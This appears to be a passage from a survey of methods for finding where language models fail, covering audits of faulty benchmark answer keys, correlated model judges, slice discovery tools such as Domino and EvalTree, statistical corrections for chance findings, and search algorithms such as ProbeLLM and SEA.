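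Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, took four physics benchmarks and collected the 250 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. Physicists reviewed the questions in their own fields. In 143 cases the question or answer key was faulty, and in 95 the model's answer was correct but the grading program rejected it. The remaining 12, about 5%, were errors by the model.

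### Searching for failures also finds bad tests

Many pipelines keep the tests that the target model fails and use them to write more tests. Some benchmark builders keep only questions that several models fail. This removes easy questions but also raises the share of faulty ones.

Suppose two models each fail 10% of the tests, independently of each other, and 3% of the answer keys are wrong. About 21% of the failures reported for either model are then false. Both models truly fail only 1% of the tests, but nearly all the tests with a wrong key are recorded as failures for both, so about 75% of their shared failures are false. Real models tend to make some of the same mistakes, which lowers this percentage.

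Wrong labels can account for a large share of apparent failures. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this share on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition that people have since relabeled. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, but the figure was 28% among photographs that one ordinary classifier got wrong and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of that last group were correctly labeled photographs of a single object in which no model recognized anything that was there, the kind of failure a tester would hope to find.

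A similar dataset, ImageNet-A, seems to have avoided the problem. It also contains photographs that a classifier got wrong, but people kept only the clear ones with a single object. One annotator in Guo's study found wrong labels on about 10% of them, no more than in ordinary ImageNet. The human selection probably helped, as did limiting the classifier to 200 types of object instead of 1,000, which Guo found weakens the effect.

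Guo studied photographs, but the same thing happened with text when AdaTest sorted its suggestions by failure score. AutoDetect also searches for low scores, and Cheng and colleagues don't report whether its reference answers became less accurate as the search went on.

### Faults in benchmarks written by people

Tests written by people can also have wrong answer keys. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In May 2026, its publisher, Epoch AI, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A June update addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

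Programming benchmarks count a program as correct only if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 27.6% of problems in one such benchmark that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left only 19% of the problems unsolved.

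OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. Some instructions left out a requirement or misled the model. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

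The best models had already passed 80.3% of those tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. So faulty tests don't always produce false failures, although the formula above assumes they do, and some may hide real ones.

Some reported failures remain after the answer keys are corrected. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, corrected questions from 15 popular benchmarks, and the leading models of the time still failed some elementary mathematics problems. With the bad questions gone, patterns in the remaining failures became easier to see, as Ansari and colleagues also found. In two of their remaining failures, GPT-5.6 Sol did the physics correctly but answered a slightly different question. In one, it correctly worked out three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but on every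 attempt added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves. In the other, it used a wavelength that the question had told it to leave out.

### Ways to get better keys

Running code is the most reliable source of answer keys where it applies. AutoBencher's mathematics tests had an error rate of 3%, although code can still give a wrong key if the generator specifies the wrong calculation. Looking up answers in documents works for factual questions, with error rates of 3% to 7%. These rates are lower than AutoDetect's 12.7%, but the two studies used different questions and reviewers. Neither study tested the same questions with and without code or documents, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from using them.

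Code is less good at comparing answers. One physics grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent expression √6P/18. Of the 95 grading errors that Ansari and colleagues found, 88 came from the two benchmarks that compare answers by fixed rules. It makes sense for code to calculate the answer and for a model to judge whether two expressions are equivalent.

Another popular remedy is to let several judges vote. This works well if they make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of n judges is worth about

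n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 on a panel of nine, which makes the panel worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 judges. All nine were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on less than one. Even a unanimous verdict could therefore be wrong up to 15% of the time.

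*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten model judges was worth about 3.5 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average across different models was 0.24. Mixing models therefore reduces shared errors but still leaves many.

The remaining option is to have people check a sample. Much of it should come from the reported failures, because bad tests are concentrated there. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen reported failures turn out to be the fault of the test, then about 40% of reported failures are real, give or take 10 points. The audits of AutoDetect, AutoBencher and Automated Capability Discovery report fairly good results overall but give no separate figure for reported failures, so the share of real ones is unknown.

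Models can reduce the amount people have to read when checking tests, but a test that passes a model's check may still be wrong. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, an automatic filter cut 731 tasks to 286 before anyone studied them closely. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, then judged 200 of the tasks broken, while a separate group of software engineers judged 249 broken. The difference was largest for tests that check too little. Guo found a proportionally larger gap on ImageNet-A, where two models acting as judges found wrong labels on 4.0% of the photographs and the human annotator found them on 10%.

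A tester who wants a corrected score, not just a list of real failures, also needs to check some of the passes. On the physics part of the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. Ansari and colleagues had looked for bad questions only among those the model failed. Removing bad questions that the model failed while keeping any that it passed inflates its score, although they point out that it had also solved some of the removed questions correctly.

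### Testing skills the generator lacks

A generator that also supplies the answer key can't reliably test a skill it lacks. Li and colleagues describe LM-Examiner, an earlier system from 2023 whose generator wrote questions from its own memory. ChatGPT answered more than 97% of them correctly, compared with about 60% of AutoBencher's. Cheng and colleagues say weaknesses become much harder to find when the target model is as good as the models testing it.

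Outside tools remove part of this limit. A generator that is bad at arithmetic can write a long sum and have Python compute the answer. It can also start from the answer, for example by having a program multiply two large prime numbers and then asking the target model to factor the product. A model can also write a test that it can't pass. GPT-4o failed some of the tasks it had written, including one with three arithmetic operations in a row.

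This doesn't help with open-ended work. One of Lu and colleagues' tasks was to invent a language for a species that communicates by echoes in dark water. No program can calculate the right answer, and a judge no better at the task than the target model may miss errors. Lu and colleagues admit that such tasks are extremely difficult to mark automatically. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, but in their survey the judge agreed with people least on the hardest tasks.

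### Generators that favor themselves

A model that writes and grades its own tests may also score itself too highly. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had models write texts for translation and then score the translations. Each model ranked itself first, even when the other models' tests agreed on a different order. Both the writing and the scoring contributed to the bias, and using the same model for both increased it. Even when asked for variety, each model wrote in its own style, which suited its own translations. More varied source texts reduced the bias but did not remove it.

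Because tests differ in difficulty, a model's raw score on its own test doesn't show whether it has favored itself. *Silencer* (2025) therefore compares the model's score with those of several reference models on the same test. It also found that some models do worse than expected on model-written tests in general, so a low score may partly reflect a poor match with the model that wrote the test.

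This bias causes a search to miss failures. If the generator and the target model share a false belief, the answer key contains the same mistake as the target's answer, and the target passes the test. Most of this evidence concerns models testing themselves, and there is less on whether they also miss failures in other models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested the hypothesis that judges from the same family share more errors than judges from different families, and found a clear difference on one dataset, where the correlation was 0.19 higher within families.

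Using a generator and a judge from a different developer is therefore a simple precaution, and can also widen the search. When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, the number of new tasks generated for GPT-4o rose from 1,330 to 2,873, including many of a kind that GPT-4o had not proposed for itself. They tended to be more abstract, on subjects such as quantum-inspired biology, which makes them harder to grade.

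## Grouping failures into regions that can be described

Users seldom send exactly the same text, so a developer can't use a list of past failures alone to predict which inputs will fail next. Suppose a model miscounts the years between 1787 and 1845. The developer can't tell whether the model has trouble with subtraction, dates or history until someone describes what this failure has in common with others and shows that new inputs fitting the description fail too.

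### Two measures of a description

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) proposes judging a description by two numbers. Coverage is the share of all the model's failures that fit the description. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, among inputs that fit. An error ratio of 0.5 means that the model gets one in three of these inputs wrong. The invented example below instead uses the failure rate, which is simply the share of fitting inputs that the model gets wrong. In the example, a tester has run 1,000 inputs and found 100 failures.

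| Description | Inputs that fit | Failures | Failure rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a number | 500 | 70 | 14% | 70% |
| Is about history | 120 | 30 | 25% | 30% |
| Asks for the time between two dates | 50 | 40 | 80% | 40% |
| Asks for the time between a BC date and an AD date | 4 | 4 | 100% | 4% |

"Mentions a number" covers most of the failures, but a user who treated it as a warning would give up 430 right answers to avoid 70 wrong ones. The last description has the highest failure rate but covers almost nothing. The description about two dates is the most useful of the four. Stringham and colleagues don't set a general threshold for the failure rate, because a model that is wrong one time in four may be tolerable in some uses and dangerous in medicine.

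These failure rates come from the same inputs that suggested the descriptions, so they are probably too high. The tester needs new inputs to estimate the rates without this bias. If 21 of 30 new questions about two dates fail, the estimate is 70%, with a standard error of about 8 points. Coverage is harder to estimate because it depends on how the tester collected the failures. If a search program tested mostly history questions, a description about history will cover a large share of the failures it found.

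### Spotlight and Domino

Slice discovery is the automatic search for failure regions, or slices, in a model's test results. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early programs sorted inputs by labels already in the data, so they could not find unlabeled groups. Later programs looked for clusters of errors in an embedding space.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, used the target model's own embeddings, taken from its last internal layer. Each input i has a position x_i in that space and a loss, a number that is larger the more confidently wrong the model is. The program places a "spotlight" with center μ and gives each input the weight

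k_i = max(1 − τ‖x_i − μ‖², 0),

so inputs near the center count most and distant ones not at all. It then adjusts μ and the width, which τ controls, to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. The weights must add up to a minimum, usually 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data, which stops the spotlight from shrinking onto the single worst error. To find another region, the program lowers the losses it has already covered and searches again.

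On a model that classified product reviews as positive or negative, one spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently called negative because it had learned only from English. Sorting the reviews by loss was much less informative, because the reviews with the highest loss were almost all mislabeled, such as a complaint about "a waste of money" with a four- or five-star rating. Looking for a region of errors therefore gave some protection against wrong labels.

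The results were less clear on questions about Wikipedia articles, where the spotlights showed little beyond broad topics. On chest X-rays, d'Eon and colleagues lacked the medical knowledge to say what some of the grouped images had in common. They didn't plant any known failures, so their experiments don't measure what share of them the method would recover.

In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built 1,235 test settings with planted failures. Each had a dataset, a model and at least one slice on which the model did badly. In some, the slice was rare in the training data or had many wrong labels. In others, the model had learned to rely on a misleading clue. A real example is a model that recognizes a collapsed lung by the chest drain doctors use to treat it, and so misses patients who have no drain yet.

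Their method, Domino, has three steps.

1. It uses an embedding model, such as CLIP for photographs, that places images and written phrases in the same space.
2. It clusters the images by their embedding, their true label and the target model's prediction together, so that a cluster tends to contain one kind of mistake.
3. It averages the embeddings in each cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's main class, and picks the phrase that best matches what is left.

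Domino doesn't need access to the target model's internal layers, so it also works on closed models. It found 36% of the planted slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On ordinary photographs, the first phrase it suggested was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the kind of slice.

The earlier methods included Spotlight's algorithm, which Eyuboglu and colleagues ran on the same embeddings. For rare and mislabeled slices of photographs, an average of 64% of Domino's ten highest-ranked images belonged to the planted slice. The next best method, which was not Spotlight, reached about half that. For misleading clues, however, a simple method that only sorts images by true and predicted label beat Domino.

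Domino still missed nearly two-thirds of slices that the researchers had chosen because people could describe them, and natural failures may be harder to find. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) found that planting only one weakness in a model makes the task easier and may misrepresent how a method performs in practice. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that the usual score checks whether the images belong to the slice, but not whether the description of the slice is right.

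### What people conclude from a slice

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether slices lead people to true beliefs about a model. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs, each containing an object that the model often failed to detect, such as a train or broccoli. Some sets came from Domino and some from PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method. The rest were random samples of the model's errors. For each set, the students described a group of photographs on which they believed the model does badly.

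The researchers then gathered photographs that fit each description and ran the model on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy for that object. By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The figures leave out 44 of the 180 descriptions because the researchers found too few photographs to check them. They used CLIP to find the photographs, which may have helped Domino a little.

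Participants found the slices from both methods easier to describe than random errors, but a description that fit well was no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the methods selecting failures. Twenty photographs of skis in fog might nearly all be failures even though the model detects most skis in fog. The three students who looked at each slice all gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices.

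Few other evaluations include this check. The user study in *HiBug2* (2025), for example, asked four practitioners which of two tools they preferred but did not test whether they had learned anything true from either one.

Researchers have also tested whether descriptions help the people who use a model. In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and co-workers taught people where GPT-3.5 tends to fail on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. The lesson did not make people more accurate when they then answered such questions with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues argue that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may realize that the model will be wrong and still not know the answer. They gave the same lesson to 20 people and asked them only whether they would use the model for each question.

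Eighteen of the 20 participants judged better after the lesson. But they answered the same questions before and after, and there was no untaught comparison group, so seeing the questions twice may explain part of the gain. The lesson also made participants worse at predicting failures on some topics. On moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. So even a correct description can mislead people if they can't easily tell which inputs it covers.

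### Finding weak skills in language models

Most of these methods were first developed for image classifiers, which output a single label. Stringham and colleagues tested how well several methods recover known weaknesses of language models. They used 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labeled with the educational standard it tests, and exam questions labeled by subject. They counted a label as a known weakness if the model got at least a third of the questions with that label wrong. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o had one known weakness, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors, and GPT-3.5 had five, which together accounted for 37.6%.

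A judge model rated how closely each method's descriptions matched the known ones, from 1 to 5. Stringham and colleagues considered a description rated 4 detailed enough to teach, while one rated 3 often left out something important. The simplest method did best, averaging about 3.6 over seven combinations of model and dataset. It was to give GPT-4o all the questions the target model had got wrong and ask what they had in common. The clustering method that Mozannar and co-workers had used averaged about 2.9, which may help explain why their lesson didn't work.

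A method could add any number of false descriptions without lowering its score, because the score measures only whether the known weaknesses appear. The known weaknesses were school topics, so the test can't show whether a method would find a failure that cuts across topics.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) organizes a whole benchmark into a tree of skills before the errors are analyzed. A program builds this tree from the benchmark's existing questions, whereas AdaTest's topic tree grows out of tests that a person accepts.

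1. A language model writes a short description of the skill that each question needs, leaving out the question's own details.
2. An embedding model turns these descriptions into embeddings.
3. The program clusters the embeddings, then clusters each cluster again, until every branch ends in a single question.
4. A language model names each branch by summarizing the names of the branches below it.

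The program then works down from the top and tests whether the target model's accuracy on each branch is significantly below a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the model gets 12 of a branch's 40 questions right. If its true accuracy were 50%, it would score that low less than 1% of the time, so the branch counts as weak. The program reports a weak branch only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are weak too. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic, the report should name abstract algebra rather than algebra as a whole.

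On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry that needs trigonometry. Zeng and colleagues also sorted held-out questions into the tree, and accuracy in the weak branches generally stayed below the threshold. When they planted ten weaknesses in simulated results, EvalTree usually recovered them better than two competing methods. They then trained a small Llama model on new problems aimed at its weak branches, and its accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as with problems aimed at mathematics in general. The weak branches can therefore help a developer choose training problems, even if the exact cause of the errors is unknown.

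A low score on a branch can also reveal a fault in how answers are judged. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a branch about ethical and inclusive communication. That branch contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

EvalTree is less suited to failures that don't depend on skill. If a model fails whenever the input is very long, those failures may be spread over many branches, so no branch stands out.

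### Regions found by chance

If a program checks enough groups, some will have high failure rates even when the failures are scattered at random. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) gives the standard warning that 100 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level will produce about five false findings.

In the invented dataset, 10% of inputs fail. A random group of 20 inputs has about a 4% chance of containing five or more failures, so a search through 200 such groups would find about nine with failure rates of 25% or higher. On fresh inputs, those groups would fail 10% of the time. The number of groups also grows quickly as properties are combined, since 20 yes-or-no properties can form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. EvalTree runs a separate test at every branch it visits. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct for the number of tests, and suggest allowing for it when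 choosing the threshold.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, wrote the descriptions first and then tested them. Their method, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and splits the questions into two halves. On the first half, it measures how much the failure rate differs between questions with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes and no labels among the questions many times to estimate how large a difference chance can produce. Properties whose differences stand out from the shuffled results are tested again on the second half, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 points.

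The first test of JANUS used 160 questions with a planted difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a renewal code in a set of tables, and some questions required a long chain of lookups from a project to its vendor, then to a subsidiary, then to the code. Claude failed 65.0% of the questions with long chains and 7.5% of the others. In several cases it stopped early and returned the vendor's or subsidiary's identifier. JANUS selected six properties on the first half of the questions and confirmed all six on the second half. But five of them were versions of the same planted difficulty, so this was closer to one success than six. The estimated effect of a long chain shrank from 67 points on the first half to 48 on the second.

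JANUS tested 7 properties on a sample from one public benchmark and 41 on a sample from another, and confirmed none of them. In one of these samples, from LongBench v2, Claude failed about half of the questions overall, but SliceLine, a program that searches combinations of properties, found a group with a 93% failure rate. The group was defined by three conditions on the length and wording of the text, and nothing showed that its failure rate would hold on new questions.

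In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, Repantis and colleagues tested 34 properties. Claude's failure rate was 36 points lower on texts dense in names in the first half of the data, but the difference was 5 points in the second half. The first difference had a p-value of 0.008, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least that large 0.8% of the time. That would be convincing if they had tested only one property, but it is weaker evidence when they tested 34.

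The Benjamini–Hochberg correction takes the other tests into account. It sorts the p-values of all L groups from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which

p_r ≤ q × r / L,

where q is the share of false findings the tester will tolerate on average. It then accepts the first r groups. With 34 groups and q = 0.10, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.003 to qualify by itself, so 0.008 isn't enough. *SubROC* (2025) searches one part of the data, tests on another, and uses a stricter version of the correction that stays valid however the groups overlap. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses the same kind of limit on false findings when flagging groups of people whom a model treats worse than average.

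The standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction also seems a better choice than JANUS's shuffled labels. When Repantis and colleagues removed every real pattern from the LongBench v2 results, JANUS still confirmed at least one false pattern 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the Benjamini–Hochberg correction followed by the same check on the second half.

These safeguards require a lot of data. In simulations with 160 questions, JANUS confirmed a single real 15-point difference in less than 9% of runs, and it took a difference of 36 or 37 points to raise that rate to about 80%. The two public benchmarks may therefore contain real failure regions that samples of 150 and 115 questions were too small to confirm. A developer who suspects such a region would do better to write or collect a few hundred inputs that fit its description than to search a small benchmark again.

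### Regions that record topic instead of cause

Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, so a cluster of errors may reflect the topic they share rather than their cause. In the invented dataset, history questions failed 25% of the time, two and a half times the average. The table below splits these questions by whether they ask for the time between two dates.

| | Asks for the time between two dates | Does not |
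|---|---|---|
| History | 28 of 35 fail (80%) | 2 of 85 fail (2%) |
| Other topics | 12 of 15 fail (80%) | 58 of 865 fail (7%) |

The model has trouble with date arithmetic, which comes up often in history questions, rather than with history in general. A developer who trained it on more history books would probably waste the effort. Fresh data wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a new sample of history questions would contain about as many dates, and the model would fail about as often. Correcting for the number of groups wouldn't help either, since the higher failure rate is real.

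For each failure, the tester needs to find a similar input that the model gets right and ask what differs between the two. *ProbeLLM* (2026) shows such pairs to the model that writes its descriptions, and clusters failures by how the answer was wrong as well as by what the question was about. Johnson and colleagues similarly suggest that slice discovery tools should show people examples that contradict their description.

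With a language model, the tester can also write the matched inputs. One set keeps the history and removes the dates, and another puts the same dates into questions about train tickets or leases. If the failures disappear from the first set and persist in the second, date arithmetic is the likely cause. This gives stronger evidence than matching questions already in a benchmark, because the benchmark questions with dates might also be longer or harder in other ways.

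A description by topic can still be useful. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model for history homework may only need to know that it gets a quarter of history questions wrong. But that figure depends on the mix of questions. If students start asking mostly about causes and people instead of dates, the failure rate for history will fall towards 2%, while the rate for questions about two dates should stay near 80%.

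## Search algorithms that steer the next test towards failure, from 2025

A search algorithm uses each test result to choose the next test, whereas slice discovery begins after testing is over. The tester sets a query budget, which is the maximum number of calls the search may make to the target model.

Suppose a tester has 100 queries, and the target model has just failed three of five questions about time zones. More questions about time zones would probably produce more failures and show how far the weakness extends. But each would use a query that could test a new topic, where failures might be more common. A gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts faces the same choice, which statisticians call the multi-armed bandit problem.

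AutoDetect and AutoBencher also use earlier scores when they write new questions, but a language model determines how. Several newer programs follow an explicit rule instead.

### Balancing new topics against known weak spots

*ProbeLLM* adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. These programs explore a tree of possible moves and spend more effort on the branches that have gone well. In ProbeLLM, each node of the tree is a test the target model has already answered, and its children are new tests the generator wrote based on it.

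1. The program runs questions from an existing benchmark until it has collected a set number of failures. These become the starting nodes of two trees, one for broad search and one for local search.
2. It chooses a tree and works down it, picking one child at each level, until it reaches a node with room for another child.
3. The generator writes a new test. In the broad tree, it sees examples of the topics covered so far and must choose a different one. In the local tree, it keeps the topic and changes a name or another detail.
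4. The generator can search the web and run Python code to write the question and to find or check the answer.
5. The target model answers, a judge compares its answer with the reference, and the program updates the counts for every node on the path.

To pick a child in step 2, the program gives each one a score and takes the highest. For a child v of a parent u, the score is

p̂(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v)).

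Here N is the number of visits to a node, and p̂(v) is the share of visits to v that produced a failure. The other term is a bonus for children that the program has rarely visited, and the tester sets its size with β.

Suppose a parent has 20 visits. Child A has produced 6 failures in 10 visits, and child B has produced 1 failure in 2 visits. The other 8 visits went elsewhere.

| | Child A | Child B |
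|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| √(ln 20 / visits) | 0.55 | 1.22 |
| Score if β = 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| Score if β = 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

At β = 0.5 the program chooses B, because two tests are too few to estimate B's failure rate well. At β = 0.1 it chooses A, which has the higher failure rate. If β is 0.5 and B's next test passes, B's score falls to 0.84 while A's stays near 0.88, so the program goes back to A.

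When the budget runs out, a language model describes what went wrong in each failure. The program clusters the failures using these descriptions and the questions. For each cluster, the program gives a language model a few typical failures and some from the edge of the cluster, each paired with the most similar test that the target passed. The pairs should keep the final description from being too broad. For example, if the target fails a question about a date in 1450 but passes a similar one about 1900, the description should mention early dates rather than dates in general.

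### ProbeLLM's results

The experiments covered 12 target models. The starting questions came from five benchmarks, which test general knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), short Python programs (MBPP), common sense (HellaSwag) and popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Each search could run up to 100 tests per benchmark, or 500 per target. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the tests and judged the answers. The table shows the discovered error rate, in percent, for half the targets.

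| Target in *ProbeLLM* | MMLU | SuperGLUE | MBPP | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 36 | 31 | 32 | 46 | 40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47 | 39 | 39 | 35 | 39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36 | 43 | 46 | 41 | 43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68 | 50 | 62 | 59 | 54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65 | 65 | 76 | 71 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 71 | 90 | 75 | 78 |

Each test cost less than $0.10, so a full search of 500 tests would cost less than $50.

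The comparison with AutoDetect used only one target, Llama 3.1 8B. AutoDetect's error rates on the five benchmarks ranged from 38% to 67%, and ProbeLLM's from 71% to 90%. However, ProbeLLM began from questions that the target had already failed, while AutoDetect began from a random sample and ran for at most three rounds. AutoDetect's judge also scored answers from 1 to 5 and counted only 1 or 2 as low, so it may have passed some partly wrong answers that ProbeLLM's judge would have marked wrong.

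It is also unclear how much the selection rule contributes. None of the paper's nine research questions compares the rule with picking nodes at random. Error rates rose with depth in the tree on four of the five benchmarks, but a random walk down the same tree might have produced a similar rise.

The paper offers a proof that the search approaches the best possible failure rate as the budget grows. It relies on a known limit for rules of this kind. After n visits to a parent, the rule will have chosen an inferior child at most about

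8 ln n / Δ² + 4.3

times on average, where Δ is the gap between that child's failure rate and the best child's. With 100 visits and a gap of 20 percentage points, the limit is about 925, more than nine times the number of visits. It therefore guarantees nothing for a search of this size. The proof also defines the best choice as the one with the highest failure rate, so a search that behaved perfectly by this standard would end up asking nearly all its questions in one region. In ProbeLLM, the pressure to find new topics comes mainly from the instructions to the generator.

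Five computer science students, four of them doctoral students, checked the results. They found the reference answer correct in 93.6% of the tests and agreed with every judge verdict they reviewed. When they saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They gave the descriptions average ratings between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5. The paper doesn't say how many tests they checked.

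These are good figures, but by the earlier calculation, with 6.4% of answer keys wrong, about 2% of the reported failures would be false for a target with an 80% error rate, and about 17% for one with a 29% error rate. The students' success at spotting the odd failure shows that clusters have a recognizable theme, but it doesn't show that the target usually fails on new questions that fit the description.

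Two models trained on a mixture of failed and passed tests improved on difficult questions that ProbeLLM had found, with the largest gains at 150 to 200 examples. Their scores on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same. Some of the improvement may be due to chance, because a model that answers inconsistently tends to do better when it retakes questions chosen because it failed them before.

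### Cluster counts and the choice of generator

*ProbeLLM* treats the number of clusters as a sign of how many kinds of failure it found. The failures it found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet formed 11 clusters averaging about 14 failures each, while the model's failures on the original benchmarks formed only two, averaging 114. But the broad search prompts the generator to keep changing the topic, which would spread failures over more clusters even if they had the same cause. A weakness in long calculations could produce one cluster in physics and another in finance. Describing the errors before clustering reduces this problem but may not remove it. A large benchmark cluster could also contain several weaknesses that the algorithm didn't separate.

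The cluster count also depends on the number of failures. Across the 12 targets, the correlation between cluster count and error rate was 0.864. Llama 3.1 8B failed about 400 of its 500 tests and GPT-oss-20b about 185, so the algorithm had more than twice as many failures to group for Llama. A fairer comparison would sample the same number of failures from each model before clustering.

Many failures did not fit into any cluster. For the five targets with published figures, the unclustered share ranged from 32% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the descriptions leave out about half of Claude's failures. On Llama 3.1 8B, ProbeLLM left 37% unclustered, compared with 61% for AutoDetect. A failure can be isolated because the search moved on from a real failure region after one test, though the paper calls unclustered failures "noise".

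Another difficulty is that GPT-5.2 judged the answers to its own tests. The paper also reports trials with two other generators, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, on four targets.

| Target in *ProbeLLM* | Error rate with Claude as generator | Error rate with Llama as generator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

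The paper presents this as evidence that the method works with different generators. But Llama is the weaker generator, so it is unlikely to be better at finding real failures in GPT-5.2. Wrong answer keys are a more likely explanation, because they would raise the error rate most for strong targets, and Ministral, the weakest target, shows the smallest difference. Claude may also have written easier questions. A human check of the tests from each generator could determine the cause.

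In a separate experiment on OpenAI's models, the error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of clusters fell from 16 to 5. One of GPT-5.2's remaining clusters concerned hyperfine splitting, a specialized topic in spectroscopy. Error rates also fell for newer Mistral models, from 81% to 57%, but the oldest and newest both had 16 clusters.

GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is the newest target model in these experiments. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues. A search might still find many failures in these models, but the results above suggest that the search would need much more accurate answer keys.

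### Following earlier errors through Wikipedia

Unlike ProbeLLM, whose generator can write about anything, *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) limits its search to Wikipedia, divided into 28.8 million paragraphs. Using GPT-4o to write questions on 800 of these cost about $30. At that price, questions on the whole collection would cost about a million dollars, so a search algorithm has to select which paragraphs to test.

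Their program, SEA (for stochastic error ascent), looks for paragraphs similar to those the target has already got wrong.

1. GPT-4o writes questions about 40 paragraphs from 13 broad categories. Counting rewordings, each paragraph has 25 multiple-choice questions.
2. If the target gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error".
3. For each source error, the program finds the 50 most similar paragraphs, comparing the embeddings of article summaries and then of individual paragraphs.
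4. It tests 40 of the paragraphs it has found, chosen at random.
5. It drops a source error if the paragraphs it led to have an average error rate below 50%, then repeats the process from step 2.

SEA gives no bonus for exploring new areas. It reaches them only through the random choice in step 4 and by dropping unproductive source errors. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the initial paragraphs. To widen the search, they tried training a small model to predict where the target would fail, but its accuracy was below 70%.

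The search ran for 20 steps, or 20,000 questions, on each of eight models. Writing the questions cost $28 to $33 per model. Answering them cost from $0.35 for GPT-4o mini to $48.36 for DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning.

When SEA and AutoBencher each used 2,000 questions, the average error rate was 38% with SEA and 30% with AutoBencher. Song and colleagues report this difference of eight percentage points as 26.7% more errors, which is the relative increase. They also report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, but this ratio means little because it compares paragraphs on which SEA's target did badly with whole types of task that the other system's target failed.

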